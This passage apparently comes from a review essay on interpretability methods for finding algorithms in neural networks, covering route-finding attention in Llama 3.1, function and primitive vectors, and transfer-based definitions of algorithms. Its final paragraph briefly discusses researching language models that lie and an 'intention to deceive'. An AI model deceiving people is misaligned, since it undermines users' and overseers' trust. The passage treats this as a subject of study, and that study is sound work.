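Eberle and colleagues tested their approach on route finding, where textbook algorithms serve as the hypotheses. Their prompt describes a hotel lobby that connects to rooms O and G. Room O connects to W and Q, and G to V and M. The model must say whether someone can get from the lobby to a given room, such as W. Breadth-first search would visit both O and G before any room beyond them. Depth-first search would finish one branch, say O, W and Q, before trying G. Eberle and colleagues looked for signs of either algorithm in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

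Eberle and colleagues began with attention in the smaller model, which has 32 layers. In 14 layers, the last token of the prompt attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path than to rooms on the wrong one, and in 3 layers it did the reverse. Attention to the goal peaked in layers 13 and 14, and around layer 19 it shifted to the correct answer. They interpret this as a gradual narrowing towards the goal rather than an exhaustive search.

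These results have simpler explanations. The question names the goal room, which is also on the correct path, so the last token could favour that path only because it attends to a letter in the question. The four yes-or-no prompts that Eberle and colleagues list all concern rooms that someone can reach, so a model that always answered "yes" would get them right without searching. Their statistical tests also seem to treat the 32 attention heads in each layer as the sample, since each test has 31 degrees of freedom, as a paired test on 32 heads would. If so, the results show that the preference is consistent across heads, but not that it extends to other graphs.

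To compare the model with the two algorithms, they turned its layers into a sequence of steps. In each layer, they picked the two rooms with the most similar vectors and treated this pair as the connection the model was examining. They compared the sequence with every order in which either algorithm could search the graph. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search in the right order and 24% matched depth-first search, even though matching steps did not have to be in consecutive layers. The larger model did not closely match either algorithm.

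This comparison assumes, with little reason, that each layer performs one step of the search. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, so it could examine several connections together, and searching this graph might need only two layers. Eberle and colleagues mention that a layer may evaluate several connections, but picking one pair of rooms per layer hides this. A single step can also take more than one layer, as in induction, where a head in a later layer needs the output of a head in an earlier one.

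Their own measurements do not support the assumption either. From layer 4 to layer 32, the pattern of similarities among the rooms hardly changed between neighbouring layers (similarity above 0.95), and they found no sudden changes that might mark the end of a step. The poor match could therefore mean that the models use neither algorithm, or that they use one in a form this method cannot detect. A hypothesis about an algorithm yields predictions about a network only when combined with a second hypothesis about how the algorithm's steps correspond to layers and vectors, and here the second was weaker. The study also involved no ablation or patching, so Eberle and colleagues did not reach their own fifth step.

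### Function vectors

Later work on primitives intervened in the model, using a technique that Todd, Li and colleagues introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave models prompts that teach a task by example. After "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", for instance, the model should answer "dirty". They averaged each attention head's output at the last token over many such prompts. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer illustrated any task. In this shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and checked whether the right answer became more probable.

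In GPT-J, a model with 448 attention heads, they kept the ten heads with the strongest average effect across tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀.

Todd and colleagues tested function vectors by adding them to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. Given a single word and no examples, GPT-J answered 5.5 per cent of questions correctly across six tasks. Adding the function vector for the task raised this to 57.5 per cent. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. Both tests included only questions the model could answer when given ten examples.

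A function vector contains more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues built a new vector from the hundred words that the antonym vector most strongly promoted, it reached 4.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original. Function vectors also had much less effect in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to finish the computation, and Todd and colleagues describe the vectors as triggering a procedure rather than carrying it out. The antonym vector identifies which function the model should compute, which is closer to Marr's computational level, but it doesn't show what algorithm the model uses to find the opposite of a word.

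The vectors can sometimes be combined. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might have to name the capital of the last country. Todd and colleagues constructed a vector for this task from three others:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item.

With this vector and no examples, GPT-J was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when it had ten examples and no vector. But a vector built the same way for translating the last item into French gave 6 per cent, compared with 45 per cent from examples. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to be effective only at the key colons in a prompt, and that attempts to use them to induce tasks without examples in Gemma 3 models failed.

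### AlgoTrace

In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) extended function vectors from whole tasks to single steps in a longer piece of reasoning. Three of them had also worked on the AlgEval proposal. The team mostly studied Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained further in reasoning. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer.

Lippl and colleagues mainly used the travelling salesperson problem, in which the model has to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. A common shortcut is the nearest-neighbour rule, always going to the closest unvisited city. In one six-city prompt, this rule gives the route 0, 5, 4, 1, 3, 2 and back to 0, with a length of 37 + 26 + 28 + 27 + 32 + 45 = 195. Brute force would compare all 60 possible routes. Lippl and colleagues also used logic puzzles, problems from the AIME mathematics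 competition, and route finding in graphs.

The method begins by sorting a model's activity vectors, one for each token of its reasoning. Lippl and colleagues took these vectors from layer 17 of Phi-4's 40 layers and divided them into 50 clusters using k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest average. They expected different kinds of reasoning step to leave the network in different states. They used Phi-4's activity even for text that Phi-4-Reasoning had written, so their comparison of the two models is a comparison of the models' texts as Phi-4 processes them.

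They labelled each cluster by looking at its tokens and the surrounding text. One cluster appeared where the model chose the closest city, and another just before it added up the length of a route. They also automated the labelling by giving GPT-4o 50 tokens from each cluster, each with the 15 tokens on either side, and asking for a label of at most ten words. They then profiled each answer by counting how many of its tokens fell in each cluster. Phi-4's answers to the six-city problem fell into two groups, brute-force search and guessing, while Phi-4-Reasoning usually started from a nearest-neighbour route and tried to improve it.

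On the logic puzzles, Phi-4-Reasoning tended to work out what would follow if a particular clause were true, while Phi-4 tended to try out values for single variables. Lippl and colleagues say they discovered this difference from the clusters. This is a better example of finding a strategy without first specifying it than the rhyming couplet is, and it is some evidence against the AlgEval proposal, which put hypotheses first and expressed doubt that AI systems could replace them. But the strategies were already visible in the written reasoning, so this success does not show that the method could find an algorithm that a model carries out without writing out its steps.

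The next step was to turn clusters into primitive vectors. Lippl and colleagues selected 35 attention heads by the method for function vectors, using simple word tasks such as antonyms and capitals, and averaged the heads' outputs over all the tokens in a cluster. They then added the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model was reasoning:

new h = h + αv.

Here h is the residual stream at a token, v is the primitive vector, and α is the injection strength. If v represents computing a distance, a positive α should make the model compute distances sooner or more often, and a negative α should do the opposite.

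### Operations or topics

Labels that come from text might describe what a passage is about rather than what the network is doing. A cluster could contain the activity for writing about distances, for example, without helping to compute them. Lippl and colleagues used a language model to sort 46 of the clusters, and it classified eight as linguistic, with topics such as punctuation and city names. Some of the other labels are too vague to identify an operation. GPT-4o labelled the nearest-neighbour cluster "Selecting best path based on edge weights", which fits brute force equally well, and it gave two clusters the same label about exploring and evaluating routes.

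Lippl and colleagues therefore defined a behavioural hallmark for each primitive, a measurable behaviour that injecting its vector should change. Before injection, they put some random routes into Phi-4's answer to give the model material to work with. The table shows how much the matching vector changed each hallmark, as a percentage of the hallmark's value without injection. For the distance sum and the final answer, a negative number means the behaviour came earlier in the text.

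| Primitive vector | Hallmark | Best layer and strength | Layer 17, α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of nearest-neighbour routes | +56.1% | +0.7% |
| Generate a path | Number of different valid routes | +143.9% | +58.4% |
| Compute a distance | Position of the first distance sum | −86.5% | −85.9% |
| Produce the final answer | Position of the final-answer tag | −81.5% | −60.5% |
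| Compare or verify, second cluster | Number of verification words | +706.5% | −26.1% |
| Compare or verify, first cluster | Number of comparison words | +1103.7% | +30.5% |

At the best settings, each hallmark responded most strongly to a vector with a suitable label. But Lippl and colleagues chose the layer and strength separately for each combination of vector and hallmark, which makes the effects look larger and more reliable than they would at a setting fixed in advance. With the same layer and strength throughout, the vectors for generating paths, computing distances and giving the final answer still worked well. Lippl and colleagues say the only exception is the nearest-neighbour vector, which they report works better in earlier layers. But their results at this setting also show no increase in verification words from either of the vectors for comparing and verifying.

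Some hallmarks separate operations from topics better than others. A nearest-neighbour route is a particular order of cities, and a model cannot produce more of them just by mentioning neighbours more often. Verification words are much weaker evidence, because a model can write "wait" or "check" without checking anything. At the setting that most increased these words, the number of different valid routes fell by 97.7 per cent. The model may have been checking the routes already in its answer, but the word count does not show this. None of the six hallmarks measures whether the model finds a shorter route.

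Lippl and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the vectors merely make certain words more likely. In the first, the nearest-neighbour vector had a considerably stronger effect when injected in the middle layers than at the end of the network, where it could affect the choice of words but no later computation. In the second, they rebuilt each vector from the hundred tokens it most promoted. The rebuilt nearest-neighbour vector raised the share of nearest-neighbour routes by 21.1 per cent, less than half the original effect. But the rebuilt comparison vector raised comparison words by 2,458.5 per cent, more than twice the original effect, so that result can be explained without assuming that the vector triggers an operation.

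### Carrying primitives to other tasks

If a primitive is a general operation, a vector extracted from one task should produce the same operation in another. Lippl and colleagues tested this by extracting vectors for two simple tasks, naming the first node of a path and naming the last. They injected these vectors into Phi-4's reasoning about the travelling salesperson problem just after it had written down a route. The first-node vector made the model mention the first city significantly more often, and the last-node vector did the same for the last city. Neither vector significantly increased mentions of the other city. This is good evidence of transfer, because each vector had its own effect and the path tasks looked very different from the travelling salesperson problem.

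The results for vectors from competition mathematics are harder to interpret. Lippl and colleagues injected vectors for solving equations, verification, planning the final answer and spatial reasoning into Phi-4, and all four made it generate more routes and a higher share of nearest-neighbour routes. It is not obvious why an equation-solving vector should have this effect, or why a verification vector should produce more routes rather than more checking. Both changes are typical of Phi-4-Reasoning, so the four vectors may have moved Phi-4 towards a general style of careful reasoning instead of adding four separate operations.

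Lippl and colleagues also added the vectors for two tasks, returning the last node of a path and returning the node with the higher reward. The combined task was to find the end node with the higher reward, ignoring nodes that were not on the paths. In one prompt, the paths end in A, with a reward of 65, and V, with a reward of 15. The prompt also lists a reward of 75 for Y, which is on neither path, so the correct answer is A. Llama-3-8B performed nearly as well with the sum of the two vectors and no examples as it did with examples. The method worked in some of the other models and failed in others, much like the earlier sums of function vectors. A grammar of primitives would need more regular rules than this, although Lippl and colleagues suggest that different models may combine primitives in different ways.

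### Inducing a step and using it

As in the rhyming experiments, a vector that reliably induces a behaviour may not be what the model uses when nobody intervenes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied this problem more directly in four Llama and Qwen language models. They compared two ways of choosing attention heads for tasks such as giving antonyms. The first was activation patching, which yields function vectors. The second was to find heads whose activity was similar whenever the task was the same, whether the prompt was in English, in another language or in multiple-choice form. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector.

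In all four models, the two methods' top five heads had none in common, and their top twenty had at most four in common. The function vectors also depended heavily on the form of the prompt. For the word "salty", a function vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but one from French examples raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and one from multiple-choice examples mostly raised that of an opening bracket. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever examples they came from.

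Both results matter for AlgoTrace. Its primitive vectors come from averages over a particular style of written reasoning, and may carry some of that style along with the operation. Concept vectors could steer the models even though patching had not identified their heads as important for the answer, so successful steering is poor evidence that a model ordinarily relies on the same activity.

Lippl and colleagues suggest that primitives should be steps researchers can induce by steering, such as choosing the nearest city, whereas researchers probably couldn't induce a step that chooses the nearest city only at the second stop. This is a practical way to decide how fine the description should be, but the case for algorithms depends on what models do without steering. Their closest evidence on this is that subtracting the distance vector made Phi-4 less likely to compute a distance. However,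 subtraction, like zero ablation, can disrupt the model for unrelated reasons. A fairer test would mean-ablate the activity in that direction and check whether Phi-4 stopped computing distances while still writing valid routes.

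## Identifying an algorithm by how fast a network learns other tasks

Researchers use circuit tracing and primitive vectors to look for an algorithm in what happens inside a network while it performs a task. The philosopher John Morrison thinks this search often fails, and that researchers should instead measure how quickly the network learns other tasks. He set out the idea in a short paper, *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024). Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) then tested it on small networks in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system’s algorithm*.

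Two difficulties motivate this approach. First, a network's inputs and outputs almost always fit many algorithms. Testing the network on new inputs or timing its responses rules out some of them but leaves many. Second, on the standard view, a network implements an algorithm if it has parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps, but researchers have not found such parts in most networks. They have found them in a few systems, including the cells flies use to keep track of their position and those owls use to locate sounds. In other networks, the parts may be too entangled to separate, or networks may rarely have them.

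Some philosophers have concluded that algorithms are useful fictions about brains and networks, like earth-centred astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions but misdescribed the causes. Morrison and colleagues would find this disappointing, because algorithms could reveal what systems with different architectures, such as the brains of two species, have in common. They propose to identify a network's algorithm from its transfer profile, the pattern of how fast it learns various other tasks.

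### From 2x + 2 to other mappings

Suppose a network has learned to output 4, 6, 8 and 10 for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. It might double the input and then add 2, computing 2x + 2, or add 1 and then double the sum, computing 2(x + 1). Both algorithms give the same answer for every number, so testing the network on new inputs can't show which one it uses. The network might also have memorised the four answers.

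Now someone trains the network further on one of two new mappings. The mapping 4x + 2 sends the same inputs to 6, 10, 14 and 18, and 4x + 4 sends them to 8, 12, 16 and 20. How much has to change depends on the algorithm the network starts with:

| New mapping | Starting from 2x + 2 | Starting from 2(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4x + 2 | One change: multiply by 4 | Two changes: multiply by 4, add ½ instead of 1 |
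| 4x + 4 | Two changes: multiply by 4, add 4 instead of 2 | One change: multiply by 4 |

A network that doubles first should therefore learn 4x + 2 sooner, and a network that adds first should learn 4x + 4 sooner. A network that memorised its four answers has to replace all of them for either mapping, so it should learn both equally fast.

Morrison compares the numbers in an algorithm to knobs. The more the knobs have to turn, the longer the network takes to learn another mapping. He regards the knobs as real, but he doesn't expect anyone to find one at a particular place in the network, because they emerge from the whole process that adjusts the weights. Under his "learning aptitude definition", a network implements an algorithm in virtue of how quickly it learns other mappings. The learning speeds therefore make it true that the network has one algorithm rather than another, and are not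 just evidence of which one it has.

Morrison and colleagues trace the underlying observation to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who reported in 1948 that rats that had wandered around a maze were quicker to learn a route between two points in it. Tolman concluded that they had already learned a map. In 1987, the philosopher Martin Davies suggested using transfer to test whether speakers of a language use certain algorithms, and vision scientists have since suggested similar tests for Bayesian algorithms. Morrison and colleagues interpret these later authors as still looking for parts that correspond to an algorithm's steps, with transfer as just another way to detect them. Morrison's definition allows a network to implement an algorithm without having such parts.

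### A hundred small networks

In their first experiment, Morrison and colleagues trained 100 networks to compute 2x + 2 for inputs between −50 and 50. Each network had one input, three hidden layers with 8, 4 and 8 neurons, and one output, for a total of 101 weights. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and the researchers retrained any that failed to learn the task.

They then fine-tuned every network on six pairs of new mappings, mx + 2 and mx + m, where m was 4, 8, 10, 12, 16 or 20. A network counted as faster at one mapping in a pair if its error on that mapping was lower in more than 60 per cent of the batches in the first pass through the data, excluding batches after both errors had stabilised. They assigned a network the algorithm 2x + 2 if, in at least five of the six pairs, it was faster at the mapping that 2x + 2 predicts it would learn faster. They applied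 the same rule to 2(x + 1). They assigned 2x + 2 to 13 networks, 2(x + 1) to 54, and neither to 33.

Other methods did not recover these groups. A network's accuracy, whether on the original range or on inputs up to 600, was not significantly related to its group. Representational similarity analysis compares networks by which inputs produce similar activity in each. By this measure, networks in the same group were not significantly more alike than networks from different groups. After the researchers matched up neurons across networks, the weights were slightly more alike within groups, but not enough to predict a network's group reliably.

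Morrison and colleagues also trained decoders, simple classifiers like those used in probing. The decoders could read both x + 1 and 2x perfectly from all three hidden layers. They point out that this is uninformative, because both quantities are linear functions of the input, so a decoder that can read x can read them too. They trained another decoder to predict a network's group from its 101 weights. Its best accuracy in 100 attempts was 65 per cent and its second best was 55 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for always guessing the largest group. But it had only 80 networks to learn from, and they accept that more might have helped.

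The weights must contain the difference in some form, because the weights, the training procedure and the data together determine how fast a network learns. The experiment therefore shows that the difference is hard to find with these methods. None of the methods involved ablation or patching, though ordinary patching would not have helped in this example. Suppose a researcher runs a network on the input 3 and replaces its intermediate result with the one from a run on 10. A network that doubles first then has 20, adds 2 and answers 22. A network that adds 1 first has 11, doubles it and also answers 22.

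### Squares, circles and 3D objects

The other two experiments used convolutional networks, a standard type for images. In the second, Morrison and colleagues generated 100,000 small pictures of squares, circles, ellipses and capsules. They put two of the shapes in a group that scored +1 and the other two in a group that scored −1. The correct label was 1 if

shape × (object shade + background shade + area) > 0,

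and 0 otherwise, with the quantities in brackets running from −1 to 1. For example, if squares score +1 and the three quantities are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the result is 0.4 and the label is 1. An ellipse with the same shades and area would give −0.4 and the label 0.

To handle the shapes, a network could use a joint detector that responds to squares and circles alike, or separate detectors whose results it combines. To tell which it uses, Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on two kinds of new label. Some regrouped the shapes, for instance by putting squares with ellipses. Others kept the groups but reversed the sign of one or more of the quantities in brackets. A network with a joint detector should learn the regrouped labels more slowly than the reversed ones, because it has to learn to distinguish shapes it had treated as the same. A network with separate detectors should learn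 the regrouped labels faster than the reversed ones.

Of 60 networks, 29 came out as joint, 24 as separate and 7 as neither. The third experiment used pictures of coloured 3D objects and a rule that multiplied some quantities together. In that experiment, 20 networks came out as joint, 36 as separate and 4 as neither. An earlier poster, *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network’s algorithm* (Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, 2025), reported a similar split among networks that classified ellipses by their area, colour and roundness.

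As in the first experiment, the other methods did not recover the groups. The failure of decoding is the most awkward for the proposal. A network with only joint detectors doesn't have to represent squares and circles separately, so individual shapes should be harder to decode from its activity. Morrison and colleagues found no significant difference. This doesn't refute their labels, because decoders, like probes, can detect information the network doesn't use, but it also doesn't provide the evidence from inside the network that could have confirmed them.

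### Six pairs and one preference

Morrison and colleagues estimate how often their first result would occur by chance. If each pair were a coin flip, the probability that at least five of six would favour the same algorithm is

2 × (6 + 1)/64 ≈ 21.9 per cent.

About 22 of 100 networks should then receive an algorithm, and the probability that 67 or more would do so is below 10⁻¹³.

This calculation assumes that the six pairs are independent, and they are not. At the start of fine-tuning, the network's output is approximately 2x + 2. The correction it needs is therefore

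- for mx + 2: (m − 2)x,
- for mx + m: (m − 2)(x + 1).

The value of m affects only the size of these corrections. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in proportion to the error, so the first adjustment for 20x + 2 points in the same direction as the first adjustment for 4x + 2 and is nine times as large. The same is true of 20x + 20 and 4x + 4. A network that initially learns 4x + 4 faster than 4x + 2 will therefore tend to show the same difference in the other five pairs, which makes the six comparisons closer to one test than to six independent ones. If the pairs always agreed, the method would assign an algorithm to all 100 networks, whatever had caused the differences in speed.

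Morrison and colleagues also added pairs with m = 32 and m = 64, repeated the classification with each of the 28 possible sets of six pairs, and found that the results agreed about 85 per cent of the time. But any two of these sets share at least four pairs, and the new pairs have the same form as the old ones. A more independent test would change the algorithms in another way, for example by taking the absolute value of the intermediate result, which turns 2x + 2 into |2x| + 2 and 2(x + 1) into 2|x + 1|. If the networks that learned 4x + 4 sooner also learned 2|x + 1| sooner, the two results would support each other.

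The differences may also be very small. If fine-tuning used inputs spread evenly between −50 and 50, the mean squared error would start at about 3,333 for 4x + 2 and 3,337 for 4x + 4. The rule for comparing speeds counts the batches in which one error is lower, however small the gap, so a slight but steady advantage is enough for a task to count as learned faster. The experiment does establish that many networks consistently learn some new tasks faster than others, but the calculation doesn't help determine whether an algorithm causes this.

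### Learning speed without an algorithm

The way gradient descent acts on the weights could be a simpler explanation for the preferences. Morrison and colleagues cite early work on linear networks for the insight that networks with the same input-output mapping can have different transfer profiles. The mathematics in that work also suggests an alternative to Morrison and colleagues' explanation.

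Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks that only multiply and add. In the simplest case, the network multiplies its input by a weight a and the result by a weight b, so its output is abx. If training aims at the output sx, the weights change over time according to

τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is a constant that sets the pace. It follows that the product ab, which is all that matters for the output, changes according to

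τ d(ab)/dt = (a² + b²)(s − ab).

The output depends only on the product ab, but the speed of learning also depends on a² + b². A network with a = b = √2 and a network with a = 4 and b = ½ both double their input, but a² + b² is 4 in the first and 16.25 in the second. The second network will therefore start to learn any new multiplier about four times as fast.

Morrison and colleagues compare tasks within a single network, so they would assign the same algorithm to a network that learned everything four times as fast. But the same effect can also reverse which tasks a network learns faster. Suppose two networks each double two separate inputs. Network A has the fast pair of weights (4 and ½) on the first input and the slow pair (√2 and √2) on the second, and network B has the reverse. Network A will learn to quadruple the first input faster than the second, and network B will learn to quadruple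 the second faster. Their transfer profiles are opposite, although both networks do the same thing to both inputs in the same two steps. They differ only in the scale of the intermediate numbers, which is like a difference in units. If the transfer profile defines the algorithm, rescaling those numbers can change the algorithm.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, derived exact solutions for a broader class of linear networks. They found that the relative scale of the two layers affects both how fast a network learns and the order in which it learns patterns in the data. A network with balanced layers learns the strongest patterns first, whereas a network with one layer much larger than the other learns all of them at about the same rate. They also changed the relative scale after an initial round of training and found that fine-tuning then converged faster for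 some scales than for others.

Morrison's networks are nonlinear, but their weights and biases can also be changed without affecting the output. Their ReLU neurons output zero for negative totals and otherwise pass the total on unchanged, so multiplying a neuron's bias and incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output the same on every input. Someone could rescale the 100 networks in this way and measure their transfer profiles again. If many of them changed groups, the profile would mainly reflect the scale of the weights and biases.

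Geometry need not be a rival to the algorithm, however. The last step in each of these networks can be written as

output = v · h(x) + d,

where h(x) is the activity of the last hidden layer, v is the set of outgoing weights and d is a constant. If d is 2, the hidden layer supplies 2x, and doubling v turns the output into 4x + 2. If d is 0, the hidden layer supplies 2x + 2, and doubling v gives 4x + 4. Gradient descent may favour one mapping over the other because the constant enters at the end in some networks and earlier in others. The learning speeds would then have a geometric explanation, but they would also reveal the order of the steps, and the steps would correspond to parts after all. The decoder that examined the weights had access to d and found little, but with 80 examples that is weak evidence. Morrison and colleagues hope for something of this kind themselves, since they suggest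 working back from the transfer profiles to new measures that would reveal the corresponding parts.

Alternatively, transfer may mainly reflect a network's representations. According to *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018), transfer between two tasks in linear networks depends on whether the tasks rely on the same input features, not on how the network has to respond to those features. If this is also true of other networks, a transfer profile would be better evidence of what a network represents than of the operations it performs, and identifying an algorithm requires knowing both.

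### One algorithm at two speeds

A better test would use networks whose algorithm researchers have identified by other means. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) provides one, though the researchers were not testing Morrison's proposal. They trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. By varying the training method, they produced some networks that used nearly all of the 256 neurons in their first hidden layer and others that left about 84 of them almost unused. Both kinds passed the same checks for the same algorithm.

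Sager and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on other operations and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) each network needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy on held-out examples.

| New task | Concentrated network | Distributed network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

The concentrated networks learned subtraction more than twice as fast as the distributed ones, mostly because they had nearly unused neurons available. When Sager and colleagues removed these neurons beforehand, addition was unaffected, but the time the concentrated networks took to learn subtraction rose from 652 epochs to 1,204. They estimated that the spare neurons accounted for about two thirds of the difference in learning time between the two kinds of network. Learning speed can therefore vary a great deal between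 networks that use the same algorithm.

Morrison's method does better than this suggests because it compares tasks within a network. Both the concentrated and the distributed networks learned subtraction sooner than multiplication, as expected, because subtraction, unlike multiplication, can reuse the representation they had developed for addition. In that sense they have the same transfer profile. However, starting from addition more than halved the time the concentrated networks took to learn subtraction, while the distributed networks learned it no faster than from scratch. Grouping networks by how much the first task helped with the second, rather than by the order in which they learned the tasks, would have separated the two kinds.

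Sager and colleagues also tried tasks that required only a new way of reading off the answer, such as adding 7 to every sum. Both kinds of network learned these tasks 2.3 to 6.6 times as fast as new networks, and neither kind had a consistent advantage. The spare neurons mattered only when the new task needed new internal features. Transfer profiles may therefore be most informative about an algorithm when the new tasks leave most of it unchanged.

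### Learning rules and frozen weights

Morrison and colleagues themselves constructed a case in which testing how fast a network learns other tasks and inspecting its parts give different answers about its algorithm. They built a tiny network by hand that multiplies its input by one weight and adds another, both equal to 2. Someone inspecting these parts would describe the algorithm as 2x + 2. Under ordinary gradient descent, the network was faster at learning 4x + 2 and similar mappings, so the two methods gave the same answer.

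They then used a second learning rule, which also penalised the distance between the weights, and the network became faster at learning 4x + 4. This penalty favours 4x + 4 because both weights rise to 4 and stay equal, whereas 4x + 2 requires one weight to move away from the other. Before fine-tuning, the network was the same in both cases and did the same calculation on every input, yet under Morrison's definition it implemented 2x + 2 with the first learning rule and 2(x + 1) with the second.

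Morrison and colleagues leave open how to respond. If a network's parts determine which algorithm it has, the transfer method misidentified the algorithm in the second case, perhaps because the network and the learning rule were so unusual. The method might still be reliable in general, although they concede that current methods for studying parts give no reason to think so. Alternatively, transfer might determine which algorithm a network has, in which case the algorithm depends on the network's learning rule. Morrison had already accepted this in 2024, and added that the algorithm also depends on the training data. He says these consequences are less objectionable than they first appear and defends them in a longer manuscript, which was unpublished when the 2025 paper cited it.

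Suppose two companies download the same language model and plan to fine-tune it with different learning rules. Until they do, the two copies perform the same multiplications and give the same answers. Yet if we identify a network's algorithm by how fast it learns other tasks, the copies might implement different algorithms, because the learning rule affects that speed. An algorithm in Marr's sense consists of steps that the model has already performed before fine-tuning, so a later choice of learning rule cannot affect them.

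A related problem arises for a model whose weights will never change, which is how most people use a language model. Morrison could reply that the test concerns how fast the model would learn if someone trained it, much as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. This reply works for a model that someone could train, provided that they specify the learning rule and the data, but not for a system that cannot learn at all. Morrison and colleagues mention this limit and recommend other methods for fixed networks, which might include the one responsible for low-level vision. They add that the largest language models might need too much fine-tuning data for the method to be practical.

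This is reasonable advice about methods, but as part of a definition it would mean that a network that can't learn either has no algorithm or has one in some other sense. Marr thought that a cash register, which doesn't learn, might share an algorithm with a child doing sums. Morrison's definition covers only neural networks, so it doesn't rule out the register having an algorithm. But if having an algorithm means one thing for the child's brain and another for the register, it is unclear what it would mean for them to share one.

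Language models can also learn from examples in a prompt while their weights stay fixed, so a researcher could count the examples a model needs instead of the training steps. This would avoid having to choose a learning rule. But the learning would then be part of the model's ordinary computation, so a difference in speed might come from how the model learns from prompts rather than how it performs the original task.

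### Whether other tasks are the only evidence

The claim that only variation across tasks can reveal a network's algorithm should be distinguished from the weaker claim that such variation adds to the evidence researchers can get from a single task.

The stronger claim is hard to defend as a claim about evidence. Anyone can read the algorithm of the two-weight network from its weights, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguished different algorithms in networks that had all learned modular addition. Morrison and colleagues also list several successful searches for parts. Someone who accepts the learning aptitude definition can reply that these findings are evidence only indirectly, because they help predict how fast a network will learn. The examples would then remove much of the reason for adopting the definition without refuting it. The main argument Morrison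 and colleagues gave for it was that the search for parts had been unproductive, but a search can have the right target even if it rarely succeeds.

Transfer doesn't avoid the original difficulty that many algorithms fit the same observations. It replaces one mapping with a series of learning speeds, but many algorithms could produce those too. To predict the speeds, a researcher has to say how far apart two algorithms are, and the answer depends partly on how the algorithms are written. If 2x is written as x + x, for example, going from 2x + 2 to 4x + 2 means adding two more terms instead of changing one number. Morrison and colleagues say they are developing a general measure of the distance between algorithms. They also have to assume how changes to an algorithm correspond to changes in the weights, much as Eberle and colleagues had to assume how an algorithm's steps correspond to layers.

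The weaker claim has better support, some of it from work that measures something other than speed. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict the positions of planets almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not been trained on. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which in Newton's theory follows from the masses and the distance. This should have been easy for a model that used Newtonian mechanics to predict orbits, but the transformer's force predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described those predictions, they got a different one for each of five sets of solar systems, and none was Newton's.

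They found a similar result with the board game Othello. Their models nearly always made legal moves, but when they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The model had apparently kept track of little more than what it needed for its original task, which nobody could have learned from its moves alone.

Even here, the evidence is more directly about what the models represent than about the steps they follow. Transfer can also fail for other reasons. For example, the orbit model might compute masses and distances in a form that a small amount of fine-tuning does not lead it to use. Vafa and colleagues partly guarded against this by using many new tasks and by training a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly. That model recovered Newton's law, so the task could be learned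 from the right information, but fine-tuning might still have missed that information if the orbit model had it.

To get similar support from learning speeds, researchers would need networks with known algorithms, built or trained so that the intermediate result is x + 1 in some and 2x in others. They could then vary the scale of the weights, the number of spare neurons and the learning rule, and see whether the transfer profile still identified the algorithm. So far, Morrison and colleagues have compared their method with an algorithm they knew in advance only on the two-weight network, and the result depended on the learning rule. Tests that carry something from one task to another without any training, such as the injection of primitive vectors by Lippl and colleagues, avoid that dependence.

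## The case for several levels, and the case against expecting an algorithm

Supporters of circuits, algorithms and transfer profiles all expect one kind of description to provide most of the explanation. Some researchers disagree because they think each of Marr's levels explains something the others don't. Others suspect that a trained network has no algorithm short enough for anyone to understand, and that much of the argument about levels is therefore about something researchers will never find.

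### A separate question at each level

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the case for several levels with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. At the computational level, researchers might claim that the model completes sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, they might claim that it finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and picks the matching verb. At the implementational level, they might point to neurons that encode the subject's number. Finding those neurons would not establish the algorithmic claim, because a model could encode the subject's number and still match the verb to the nearest noun.

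He and colleagues also apply the scheme to deception. Before looking for the parts responsible, researchers would have to define lying for a language model and find out which inputs lead to it. They could then ask how the model represents the truth and how it combines this with an intention to deceive. He and colleagues think interpretability has concentrated on the parts and neglected the computational level. That neglect could mislead researchers here, because a search for a deception circuit without a definition of deception might find the parts the model uses to write fiction.

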